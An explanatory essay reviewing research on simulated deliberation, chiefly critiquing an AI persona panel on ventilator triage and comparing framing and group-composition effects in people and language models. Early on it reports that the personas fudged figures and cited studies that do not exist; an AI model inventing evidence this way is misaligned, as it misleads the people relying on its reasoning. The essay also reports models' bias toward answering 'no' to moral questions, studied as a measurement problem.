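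This matters for Zohny's inference because adding a lawyer and a Kantian, neither of whom has special knowledge of survival rates, shouldn't make reallocation less effective at saving lives. The lower estimate could be random variation between runs, or the model could have produced a figure that fitted the conclusion it was already heading towards. Zohny acknowledges that the personas sometimes fudged numbers and cited studies that don't exist. The legal adviser's claims need checking for the same reason, especially as they seem to have affected two other votes.

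### How often would the votes change anyway?

Suppose that replacing the two personas had no effect at all. Some returning personas might still vote differently on a second run. If each persona's vote differs between two runs with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of the four differ is

$$P = 4p^3(1-p) + p^4$$

The first term covers the four ways in which exactly three votes can differ, and the second covers the case where all four do.

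| Chance that one persona's vote differs | Chance that at least three of four differ |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 8.4% |
| 0.5 | 31% |

The first two rates are how often Jang and colleagues saw GPT-6-sol and the least consistent of their six models change survey answers when asked again. Chance would be a poor explanation of Zohny's result at a rate of 0.16 but a good one at 0.5.

Votes taken after a debate probably vary more than survey answers do, because each speech depends on the ones before it and a small difference in an opening statement can change the rest of the debate. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) reports figures from a system in which three agents argued for rival policies and seven evaluators read the debate and ranked the policies. Each evaluator had instructions to judge from a certain perspective, such as practicality or risk tolerance. In one experiment, Sela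 ran the same housing policy debate 35 times without changing which model played which role.

The evaluator told to be pragmatic gave its most common answer in 91% of these runs, compared with 74% for each of the evaluators focused on performance and risk, and only 49% for the one that preferred simplicity. At these rates, two runs would disagree about 16% of the time for the pragmatic evaluator, around 40% for the performance and risk evaluators, and more than half the time for the simplicity evaluator. Four personas with these rates would produce at least three changed votes between 13 and 17% of the time. Sela used small models that run on a home computer, and a larger model might well be more consistent, so this is only a rough guide to ADEPT.

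The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because all the personas respond to the same transcript. If one striking argument can move several votes together, joint changes become more common. At the extreme, if all four votes always change together, the chance of a joint change is $p$, so the 1.4% in the table becomes 16%.

Zohny's better evidence is the direction of the changes. The nurse and the consequentialist moved from a policy that allows withdrawal to one they understood to rule it out, and the virtue ethicist moved to the policy that forbids it most explicitly. All three changes fit the two new personas' arguments. In the transcripts, the nurse's argument also changed after the legal adviser described the possible consequences of withdrawal. Random variation would be less likely to produce such a consistent pattern, though it could if an early speech in the second debate happened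 to dwell on the harms of withdrawal.

The stated reasons can't establish whether the debate influenced the choice, because a model that was going to choose Option 2 anyway would still tend to justify it with arguments from the transcript. A ballot before the debate or a sealed monologue would help.

### Why both panels might choose the same policy

Option 2 won with two different sets of moral outlooks, but Sela's experiments suggest that this may not make it a robust choice. When one small model played every part, the same housing policy won 23 of 25 runs, even though the evaluators had instructions to apply different values. In a second scenario, about child welfare, the same option won all 25. The number of evaluators who backed the winning option varied from run to run, so support can change while the winner stays the same, even if the panel's membership doesn't change.

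Base-model lean, the position a language model tends towards whatever persona it is given, probably explains much of this stability. When Sela gave each evaluator a different model, public housing no longer dominated. Rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing 12 and deregulation 3, with 5 ties. The child-welfare result hardly changed. The favourite still won 32 of 35 runs, but it offered families far more help than the alternatives and was meant to be more appealing. Running ADEPT's debates on several models would show whether the Option 2 result is more like the housing result or the child-welfare one.

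Option 2 also benefited from not mentioning ventilator withdrawal. Options 1 and 4 allow withdrawal and Option 3 forbids it except when treatment is futile, but Option 2 only explains how to rank patients and break ties. Personas nevertheless thought it ruled withdrawal out, and for several of them this was a main reason to support it. A hospital that adopted Option 2 as written would still have to decide what to do when a patient on a ventilator got worse and a higher-ranked patient arrived.

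The personas may also have overestimated the effect of the equity provision, which applies only when two patients tie on prognosis. Ties will be rare if doctors use a detailed score, and the extra weight for deprived areas will then hardly matter, but it could decide a large share of cases if doctors sort patients into three or four broad bands. The disability-rights advocate's support makes more sense with broad bands, but the policy doesn't specify which method to use.

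An option that leaves the hardest question open can attract people who would disagree about the details, and human committees often agree on vague wording for this reason. The four votes for Option 2 in each debate are therefore weaker evidence of a shared position than four votes for an explicit rule would be. An easy test would be to split Option 2 into one version that allows withdrawal and another that forbids it.

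### Evidence from repeated triage debates

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) provides better evidence that changing one participant's ethical framework affects the others, although its debates were between pairs of agents instead of panels. Two agents negotiated for three rounds over how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and surgery among eight patients. One agent followed one of six ethical frameworks, using passages the system retrieved from relevant documents. There were 600 debates, and each pairing faced 50 different groups of patients. In half of the debates, the partner had no framework and received the same instructions every time, which makes it comparable to ADEPT's returning personas.

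The partner's final proposals depended heavily on the first agent's ethical outlook. When the first agent was a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for disadvantaged people, the partner's proposals met on average 66% of the needs of whichever patient did worst. When the first agent was a follower of John Rawls, the average was 37%. This supports Zohny's general claim that one participant's outlook can change what another proposes.

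It also shows that an agent's label may be only loosely connected to its behaviour. Rawls's theory gives priority to the worst-off, so a Rawlsian negotiator ought to be good for the patient who does worst, but it wasn't the best at this. The utilitarian agent wasn't the best at its own task either. Its proposals scored 5.17 on expected survival, while the prioritarian's scored 5.54. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models have an underlying prioritarian lean. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is the scoring, which counts a patient's need as met if the patient receives any amount of the resource. An agent that spreads resources thinly will therefore do well on several measures at once. In either case, a researcher can't assume that an agent labelled utilitarian will find the allocation that saves the most lives.

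### Comparing the personas with the public

After discussions in Maryland, 58% of lay participants accepted that doctors should sometimes move a ventilator from one patient to another. In ADEPT's first debate, two of six personas voted for a policy that explicitly allows this, and in the second, none did. The personas seem more cautious than the public, though the results are only loosely comparable.

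The main difficulty is that the questions differed. The Maryland discussion asked whether providers may *ever* reallocate a ventilator. Someone could answer yes, with a few extreme cases in mind, and still vote against a policy of reviewing every patient every 48 hours. Zohny never put the Maryland question to his personas, and the nurse in the second debate might have answered yes to it. Marylanders were also discussing a hypothetical influenza pandemic years before COVID-19, under American law, so an argument from the European Convention would have been irrelevant to them. The personas were also built to represent ethical frameworks, so they are not a sample of any public.

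The reasons are easier to compare. Health and disaster professionals in Maryland worried about the legal consequences of withdrawal and the distress it would cause staff, two of the drawbacks that the consequentialist raised in the second debate. Yet 78.6% of those professionals accepted reallocation in some situations. The personas raised concerns that real clinicians share but seem to have given them more weight, though the difference in the questions may explain the gap.

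A British survey allows a comparison within the same country. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) surveyed 763 people selected to resemble the UK population. Respondents imagined a patient who had not improved after two weeks in intensive care, and a new patient with a better chance of survival. In three of the four versions, 58 to 86% would give the ventilator to the new patient, slightly fewer than when neither patient had started treatment. In the fourth, where the chances of survival were almost equal (51% and 49%), support fell to 34%.

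So most of the British public accepted, at least in clear cases, what the second panel rejected. These results aren't directly comparable either, because the survey gave exact survival chances, didn't mention lawsuits or demoralised staff, and involved no discussion among respondents. This format emphasises survival rates more, and legal risk less, than a debate with a legal adviser does.

Wording greatly affects apparent support for reallocation. In *Health Professional vs Layperson Values and Preferences on Scarce Resource Allocation*, lay respondents' average agreement score was 9.04 for the aim of saving the most lives, but only 5.40 for taking life support from people less likely to survive so that others could use it. Health professionals averaged 8.76 and 6.41. People can strongly support the goal but be lukewarm about one of the most direct ways of achieving it. Similarly, ADEPT's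 second panel backed policies based on prognosis but voted for none that explicitly allowed withdrawal.

Option 2's lottery has some public support in Britain, though support depends on how much the lottery decides. About half of Wilkinson and colleagues' respondents would toss a coin between two new patients with survival chances of 51% and 49%, which is close to a tie-breaker. But Kuylen, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, found strong opposition to lotteries among 22 Londoners who met online for four two-hour workshops in 2020. One participant felt that a lottery was inappropriate when people's lives were involved. The workshops presented the lottery as a way of treating everyone equally from the start, not as a tie-breaker, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

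The Londoners also disagreed about whether favouring vulnerable groups would correct an injustice or amount to discrimination. Option 2 favours deprived areas, and no policy on ADEPT's menu offered its other features without that preference. The personas also could not vote for what the Londoners wanted in practice, which was guidance that a team of doctors could depart from in a particular case. Unlike a human panel that is free to write its own recommendations, ADEPT's personas could not reject the terms of the choice on the ballot.

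### What the system is good for

Besides the invented citations, Zohny acknowledges a problem he calls "philosophical neatness", meaning that the personas argue from clearer and more consistent principles than members of a real committee would. He accepts that the underlying model's leanings may influence all the personas, and that the debates lack the hierarchy, emotion and politics of a hospital meeting. The choice of personas also matters a great deal. If nobody includes an indigenous health advocate, for example, certain injustices may never come up.

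He also asks who should decide whether a persona represents its viewpoint fairly, and suggests peer review. *Ethics Training Agents* took a step in this direction. Its designers agreed on three general ideas that each persona should contribute at every stage of a discussion. This tests whether a persona matches its designers' understanding of a theory. For a disability-rights advocate, having disabled people review the arguments would be more useful, since they could say which ones were missing.

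In the post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Zohny defends ADEPT as "a controlled laboratory for moral reasoning" and denies that it is an oracle. He sees it as useful for mapping a disagreement and exposing arguments a committee may have overlooked. He keeps a full log of prompts, replies and votes so that others can inspect how a panel reached its result.

This is a good defence of the system as a source of arguments. If the legal adviser raises a risk that a hospital hadn't considered, the hospital can ask a lawyer about it, whether or not the same point would come up in another run. But describing the system as a "laboratory" is a stronger claim. To show that membership altered the votes, Zohny would have needed to rerun each panel.

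Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the two debates. A rerun could follow the design of *A deliberation experiment*, a tutorial for the LLMRagent software package, which varies whether a three-member panel includes a fiscal sceptic and runs each version repeatedly. The tutorial also warns that simulated agents are "models of discourse, not of people". Zohny replaced two personas at once, so separating their effects would take four panels: the original, one with the Kantian replacing the Catholic bioethicist, one with the legal adviser replacing the care ethicist, and one with both changes. Twenty runs of each would make 80 debates, fewer than the 120 that Sela ran on ordinary consumer hardware. Zohny's explanation would be much more convincing if the nurse and the consequentialist usually supported Option 1 in panels without the legal adviser and usually opposed it in panels with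 the adviser.

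## How the framing of a question moves citizens and language models

ADEPT's personas chose among policies that Zohny had written, and they might have voted differently if he had described the same policies in other words. Wording can sway people too. A fair comparison requires knowing which changes of wording sway personas and people, by how much, and whether discussion strengthens or weakens the effect.

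### How far wording moves individual judgment

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain programme when told that 400 people would die under it.

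*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described a moral choice either by its good outcomes or by its bad ones. Where each person saw only one wording, the average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.50, meaning that the two groups' average answers differed by half a standard deviation. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.28.

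If underlying attitudes follow a bell curve and half the people who read one wording accept an option, about 69% of those who read the other wording would accept it at *d* = 0.50, and about 59% at *d* = 0.22. By the same conversion, Tversky and Kahneman's original gap is equivalent to a *d* of about 1.35, so a persona panel that reproduced it exactly would be far more sensitive to wording than people usually are.

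The average also rests on a narrow set of cases. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions of it. The effect was somewhat smaller outside the original problem (0.46 against 0.55) and hardly depended on whether participants were students or whether they took part online. The average can't show whether framing moves everyone a little or a few people a lot, which matters for a panel of six.

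Organisers of a mini-public decide which considerations to put first, for instance whether to present a question about pensions as one of public debt or of fairness to people who have worked for forty years. They rarely have to choose between two logically equivalent descriptions. Political scientists use the word "frame" in both cases, but the two versions of the pension question contain different information, so someone who changes her answer after reading about debt may be responding sensibly to a point she had overlooked.

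### What conversation does to a frame

James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested the second kind of frame in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read an article about campaign finance reform, which would limit the money flowing into American elections. The article presented reform either as a threat to free speech or as a way to curb special interests. Some participants then gave their opinions without discussion. Others first talked in a group whose members had all read the same version, or in a group that mixed readers of the two.

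Without discussion, people who had read about special interests were more favourable to reform than people who had read about free speech. This gap remained after discussion among people who had read the same version, but disappeared when groups included readers of both versions. The framing effects were short-lived, even among people who had never heard the other side.

One can read this as a composition effect, since the groups differed in what the other members had read. It is less clear how much the conversation itself contributed. In survey experiments by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004), opposing frames largely cancelled out when people were given both, even without discussion. The mixed groups may have worked mainly because each half told the other what was in its article.

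The result is also less reassuring for citizens' assemblies than it first looks, because members usually get the same briefing booklet and hear the same witnesses. This makes them more like the groups that had all read one article. Members bring their own frames from work, family and the news, but whether these offset the official frame depends on how much the organisers let members discuss them.

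### The frame around a deliberation and the frames inside it

Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation*, distinguishes two levels at which organisers can influence a panel before anyone speaks. The meta-frame comes from who pays for the event, where it takes place, and which experts and interest groups get a hearing. It shapes what sort of occasion participants think they are attending. The frames within the deliberation come from the briefing material's title, its choice of facts, the policies it lists and the arguments it gives for each.

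Barisione's example is Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll that brought 367 people from 27 countries to Brussels in 2007. Opinion shifted most on pensions, where opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66% to 42%. The number strongly in favour did not change, but more people became moderately favourable or unsure.

Notre Europe, a think tank committed to European integration, initiated and coordinated the event, and the organisers consulted members of only four of the European Parliament's eight political groups about the arguments. The briefing material gave arguments for and against each of four policy approaches, but it opened by warning that an ageing population would have serious consequences for the economy, and the only facts it gave were about ageing and the shrinking workforce. Only the last four of its 18 arguments raised fairness, the strain of heavy work or the risk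 of ending up poor. Barisione calls this a frame of "economic consequences".

This is why Barisione thinks opposing arguments are not enough. Someone who accepts that the question is about affordability can still object that a higher retirement age would save less than its supporters expect, but that counterargument keeps the question about affordability. A counterframe changes what the question is about, for example by treating a pension as something people have earned and governments have promised. A booklet can contain equal numbers of arguments for and against a policy and still offer only one frame. Barisione proposes asking unions, parties, academics and others how they would each define the problem, then including every main definition in the briefing and among the speakers. He would also have independent "reframers" encourage participants to question the official definition early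 on.

Barisione's diagnosis of the pensions poll is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the frame caused the shift. People may have found the case for later retirement convincing, and he accepts that only a purpose-built experiment could separate the two explanations. His method also relies on one reader's interpretation of a short document, and it can't detect frames that participants introduced at their tables, as the Texans did when they brought up family in the ventilator discussions.

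Barisione's distinction applies easily to persona panels. Every policy in ADEPT relied on prognosis, which in his terms was a frame within the deliberation. A Kantian or a care ethicist could argue for a counterframe but could not vote for one.

### Two climate assemblies with different remits

Britain and France convened national climate assemblies at almost the same time. Demski, Cherry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations*, using their observations of the meetings and the published materials.

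| | Climate Assembly UK | French Citizens' Convention on Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by | Six committees of the UK Parliament | President Emmanuel Macron |
| Members | 108 | 150 |
| Main meetings | January to May 2020 | October 2019 to June 2020 |
| Target in the question | Net zero emissions by 2050 | A cut of at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 |
| Values in the question | None stated | "In the spirit of social justice" |
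| Members' main task | Judge options that experts had prepared | Develop proposals of their own |
| Result | 50 recommendations | 149 measures |

Both questions took a target as given and asked how to reach it, so neither assembly was very open. The French one was more open because "at least 40%" left room to argue for a higher target and the reference to social justice made the distribution of costs part of the task. That phrase had a political history, since Macron called the convention largely in response to the Yellow Vest protests, which had begun over a planned increase in carbon tax. A civil society group called Gilets Citoyens negotiated the French question with the government, whereas in Britain policymakers fixed the specifications and expert advisers designed the question.

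The difference continued in the meetings. British members who worked on land travel had to rank three future scenarios, each a package that experts had assembled. Their first choices split evenly between two scenarios, so the final report combined these into a ban on new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 and a cut in car use of 2–5% per decade. This became one of the assembly's best-known recommendations, but nobody had voted on those figures separately, and a member might have ranked a package highly for some other feature.

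Expert wording also appeared in the members' reported reasons. One slide listed the benefit that "air quality will also improve quickly", and the report attributed almost the same words to assembly members. The members may have agreed with the point, but the report gives little idea of what they would have said without the slide.

French members wrote and revised their proposals over several sessions. The 28 people in the consumption group gave regulating advertising the lowest priority of eight early ideas, an average of 3.29 out of 5. They kept working on it, and 89.6% of the full convention eventually voted for a set of restrictions that included a ban on advertising the most polluting products. The convention also proposed a law against ecocide, meaning severe destruction of the environment. It is hard to see how the British travel group's procedure could have produced either proposal.

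However, an open agenda gave some members power over others. The organisers dropped a planned discussion of the carbon tax after objections that may have come from only a few people. Members also had to vote on whole blocks of measures at the end, so the French majorities are no easier to interpret than the British scenario rankings. Neither assembly dealt seriously with economic growth. Some members of the French consumption group wanted to discuss changing the economic system but had no structured way to do so.

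The comparison is good evidence that the procedure limited what each assembly could recommend, but weaker evidence about the effect of the question's wording. Fairness became a leading principle in Britain although the question never mentioned it, perhaps because experts raised it or because people care about it anyway. The memberships also differed. The British organisers balanced their draw for attitudes to climate change, but the French did not. The French members were more favourable to climate policy than the public, so some of the bolder French proposals may reflect who was selected.

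The British result on ambition shows how easily an analyst could confuse these influences. Two proposals to reach net zero before 2050 failed to win a majority, but the members had heard no evidence for an earlier date, and 2050 was the premise of the whole exercise. The votes therefore may not mean that informed citizens reject faster action. A persona panel given the same question and evidence might return the same verdict, but that would be little evidence that it could represent the British public on a question with no date in it.

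### How models respond to wording

Experiments on language models have mostly tested smaller changes than these. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others a moral rule against a larger benefit.

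Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm that results from doing nothing over harm that results from acting. People have this bias, and the four language models tested had it more strongly. The difference was largest for altruism. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before.

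The second bias concerned the form of the question. A consistent respondent who says yes to "should I do this?" will say no to "should I refrain from this?". Among people, results for the two forms differed by 4.6 percentage points. Among the models, the gap ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points, because they tended to answer no to both.

Commercial fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful chatbot, may cause these biases. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a further test in which the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 showed both biases. Neither the version without that training nor Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, showed them. If this holds more widely, the models that follow persona instructions best may be worse stand-ins for people on these questions than models without commercial fine-tuning.

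Omission bias could also help explain why ADEPT's personas seemed more reluctant than the public to let doctors withdraw a ventilator. If the model behind them had the same bias, the whole panel would have leaned against withdrawal before the legal adviser spoke. A researcher could check this by describing a hospital where ventilators pass automatically to the patient with the best prognosis unless a doctor intervenes. If the panel favoured reallocation there but opposed it in Zohny's version, it would be responding largely to which outcome requires a doctor to act. People might shift too, so the researcher would also have to give both cases to a human group.

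### Newer models and the word "no"

Cheung and colleagues tested models from 2024, which are now well out of date. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas, over 1.35 million trials. It tested some of the models at several settings for how much they reason before answering.

Huang's method separates a model's moral stance from its attachment to a form of words. In each dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses this option when endorsing it means saying yes, and $p_-$ the probability when endorsing it means saying no. Then

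$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here $z$ estimates the stance and $b$ the effect of the answer's form. Suppose a model answers yes to "do you approve?" 70% of the time and yes to "do you oppose?" 60% of the time. Then $p_+ = 0.7$ and $p_- = 0.4$, which gives a stance of only 0.1 and an effect of 0.3 towards yes. A researcher who asked only the first question would report a clear majority in favour.

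The pull may come from the word itself, from its place in the list of options, or from a tendency to affirm whatever proposition the model is given, which Huang calls verdict attachment. Huang separated these causes by reversing the order of the options and by replacing yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B.

With reasoning switched off, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall pull of −0.91, where −1 would mean answering "no" to every question. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21, though fewer of the model's answers were usable than Huang had planned. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a pull of −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary check that reverses the question. Yet its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest in the study. Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting had only small biases of every kind. Newer and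 larger models were not reliably better, and more reasoning changed the biases but did not remove them.

The models had fairly stable underlying moral positions. When Huang asked them to rate each option on a scale, they gave similar answers to logically equivalent versions of the question. Their free-text decisions, classified by a second model, agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). Framing effects are therefore fairly easy to reduce. A persona panel should record its members' views as ratings or free text, or at least put every question both ways.

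Human ballots have a similar weakness, but they tend to lean towards agreement. Climate Assembly UK asked members whether they agreed that each policy should be part of reaching net zero, and they endorsed nearly all of them. Demski and colleagues suspect some acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with what a questionnaire proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the same tendency in an earlier generation of models and found a lean towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, changing a neutral A/B question into a yes/no question raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. A persona panel that filled in the British ballot could therefore differ from the assembly on many policies even if its members held the same views.

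### Two ways to diverge from people

Most of this evidence concerns models that react to wording people largely ignore, such as the labels on the options. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences do not hold. ADEPT's policies are numbered, so anyone who reruns those debates should shuffle the numbers.

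A model could also fail by ignoring moral framing that affects people's answers. If people support a climate policy more when the question mentions social justice, but a persona panel gives the same answer either way, the panel has missed something that matters to the public. A robustness test would not reveal this failure, because the panel's answers would look consistent.

There is much less evidence about this second failure. *A moral Turing test* reports that two old OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 family reproduced a well-known human pattern, in which people are less willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they would have to push the victim than when they would only divert a trolley. At least some models, then, respond to features of a case that matter morally to people, though these two are not a good guide to current models. This is not strictly a framing effect, because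 pushing someone is a different act from diverting a trolley. McDonald and colleagues excluded experiments that, like this one, changed the facts of a case.

A single score for sensitivity to framing can make a model look similar to people even when the two respond to different changes in wording. If mentioning social justice moved people by 10 percentage points and the model by none, while reversing a yes/no question moved the model by 10 points and people by none, both would have an average sensitivity of 5 points. A useful test has to vary both kinds of wording within the same cases and compare people and models on each. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) offers a starting point. It takes 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and creates versions with surface edits, a different point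 of view or cues meant to persuade. Testing human readers on the same versions would show which of these changes a faithful simulation should ignore.

### Would debate cancel a frame among personas?

No study appears to have had personas given different frames discuss a question together, as Druckman and Nelson did with people. The closest work, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), tested separate instances that could not communicate. Framing changed their decisions even when the options were logically equivalent. The size of the effect differed between model families but was consistent within each.

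That consistency is a problem for a panel in which one model plays every persona. Majority voting removes errors that differ from member to member, but if all six personas lean towards "no", so will the vote. Discussion may not help either. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study based on logic puzzles, cites earlier findings that agents with similar training can reinforce one another's mistakes. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate sometimes left a group of models with worse answers than it would have reached without debating, particularly when a weaker model joined a stronger one. These studies concern tasks where some answers are better than others, so they show that debate doesn't reliably correct errors, but not whether it would cancel the influence of a frame.

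Running the missing experiment would be cheap. Each persona would read either the free-speech article or the special-interests one, then answer alone, after a debate among personas that had read the same article, or after a debate in a mixed panel. In each condition the framing effect is the difference in support for reform between readers of the two articles:

$$F = S_{\text{special interests}} - S_{\text{free speech}}$$

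If personas behaved like Druckman and Nelson's participants, $F$ would be about as large in the same-article panels as among personas answering alone, and close to zero in the mixed panels. The researcher would need to randomise who speaks first, because *When Order Matters* (2026) describes a bias towards the first speaker in such debates.

Two further conditions would make the result easier to interpret. In one, a persona would read both articles and talk to nobody. If $F$ vanished there too, the mixed debates might have worked only by putting the second article's points into the shared transcript. The other, a sealed monologue, would show how much a frame's effect fades or grows when a persona only repeats its own view.

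The researcher would also have to decide how long to keep the article in a persona's prompt. A person reads it once and remembers some of it, and the framing effects Druckman and Nelson found soon faded. A program can include the full text in every request, which keeps the frame at full strength throughout the debate, or only in the first. Because this choice could change $F$ by itself, the researcher should test both options.

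## How the make-up of a group changes its conclusions, among people and among personas

When Druckman and Nelson put readers of two opposing articles in the same groups, the framing effect disappeared, so people's conclusions can depend on who else is in the group as well as on what they have read. Other researchers have studied the effects of a group's make-up by grouping people by opinion or by seating politicians among ordinary citizens. Their findings conflict, probably partly because only some organisers used moderators and rules of discussion. The closest experiment with personas varied the characters' politics, personality and four other traits, but included no human debates.

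### Like-minded groups in Colorado

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met separately from groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

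Psychologists call it group polarisation when a group ends up further in the direction it already leaned. One usual explanation is that most of the arguments in a like-minded group support the same side, so members hear new reasons for what they already believe and few reasons against it. The other is that members may adjust their views to fit in.

*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) later reported that the Coloradans' opinions became more extreme and more alike even when stated anonymously, so they weren't just telling their groups what they wanted to hear. But the experiment compared like-minded groups of liberals and conservatives with each other, not with mixed groups, so it doesn't show how the participants' opinions would have changed in mixed groups.

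### Like-minded and mixed groups in Finland

Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, compared like-minded groups with mixed ones. They sent 14 questions about immigration to a random sample of 12,000 adults in the Turku region of Finland and scored the 4,681 replies from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive). They left out people near the middle and randomly assigned volunteers from each side to either type of group.

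In spring 2012, 207 people took part for a day. Ten groups had only permissive members, five had only restrictive ones, and eleven had four of each. Everyone heard a short factual briefing. A trained moderator then read rules about respecting other opinions, giving reasons and staying open to other points of view. Each member proposed a theme, and the group talked for just over three hours. Moderators stepped in only if somebody dominated, withdrew or was disrespectful, or if the conversation stalled.

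| Participants | Type of group | Change in score after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 44 restrictive | Mixed | Up 1.8, from 4.33 to 6.12 |
| 42 restrictive | Like-minded | Up 0.67 |
| 44 permissive | Mixed | No significant change |
| 77 permissive | Like-minded | Slightly up, barely significant |

Restrictive participants moved about 1.1 points further in mixed groups than in like-minded ones. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so this difference is an effect of group composition. Even in groups with no permissive members, though, restrictive participants moved more than a third as far as those in mixed groups. Permissive participants barely moved in either setting. Participants learned about equally well in both types of group.

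### Why the results differ

Grönlund and colleagues credit the procedures of a mini-public, which the experiments behind the theory of group polarisation mostly lacked. A shared briefing gives a one-sided group material its members might not have brought themselves. Having to give reasons makes weak arguments easier to spot, and somebody may play devil's advocate.

This is plausible, but the Finnish experiment can't establish it. All of its like-minded groups met with a moderator, so nobody can tell which of the moderator, the rules and the briefing made the difference, if any did. The two studies also took place in different countries and covered different issues. The restrictive Finnish groups were milder than the researchers had planned, because 97 of the 183 restrictive people they invited stayed away, and those absentees held harsher views on average than the people who came.

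Another reason for caution is that all three significant changes were towards more permissive views, including the small shift among permissive people talking to each other. If the rules simply limited polarisation, they should have restrained both sides. Perhaps the event itself favoured permissive answers, since university researchers ran it, the rules stressed respect, and the briefing left out contested subjects such as crime and unemployment. Some restrictive participants may have softened their questionnaire answers without changing their views.

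In *Deliberation and Polarization*, a laboratory experiment, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation, which made polite answers more costly. They met in like-minded or mixed groups, which decided either unanimously or by taking the median proposal. Discussion consistently moved the allocations towards benchmarks of fairness, even in like-minded groups, so like-minded groups don't always polarise. Polarisation may be weaker for a sum of money, which often has an obvious fair division, than for a question such as affirmative action, which doesn't.

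Averages also hide people who moved the other way. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) compared the Finnish participants who became more extreme with those who became more moderate, and found that their socioeconomic, cognitive and affective profiles were similar. Opinion change may therefore be hard to predict from the profile in a persona prompt. Who else was in the group seems to have mattered more, because in the same experiment the scarcity of immigrants in the groups helped to explain why some opinions hardened. Two groups that favoured restricting immigration could have had the same average score beforehand even if only one of them included an immigrant.

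### Politicians among citizens

The Irish Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chairman. It considered ten topics, including same-sex marriage, the voting age and the electoral system. Critics expected the politicians to dominate. The organisers responded with trained facilitators, mixed tables of about eight people that changed between meetings, and secret ballots, which stopped parties from enforcing how their members voted.

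In *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum*, Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2019) found little sign that the politicians took over. In surveys from seven weekends, citizens agreed in 14% of their responses that some participants tended to dominate, compared with 9% for politicians. One citizen said of the politicians, "They'd say what they had to say, and then they'd shut up."

The politicians did talk more. They held a third of the seats but made 39% of the contributions that note-takers counted at the tables (356 of 916). That is about 27% more per seat than the citizens made, a difference Farrell and colleagues consider slight. Note-takers counted a murmur of agreement the same as a long speech, so the gap in speaking time could have been larger or smaller. Complaints about domination peaked at 20% of all responses on the weekend about parliamentary reform, a subject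 on which politicians had expertise and strong views.

The politicians who attended the Convention were slightly more liberal than their colleagues in parliament, and on most topics they started out keener on change than the citizens. Farrell and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that this affected the Convention's conclusions. The exception was electoral reform, where 71% of citizens but only 43% of politicians favoured change beforehand, and opinion then moved towards the politicians' view.

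The evidence for this exception is thin. Only 24 citizens and seven politicians gave their starting position. Of the 20 members who began in favour and also answered afterwards, five turned against reform, while two of the 11 opponents came to support it, a net shift of three people against reform. There was no parallel convention without politicians, and the citizens might have become less supportive of reform anyway once they had studied it. Even if the politicians persuaded them, they may have used good arguments, since they knew more than most people about how elections work. Farrell and colleagues nevertheless advise against giving a mixed forum topics in which politicians have a personal interest, which seems sensible.

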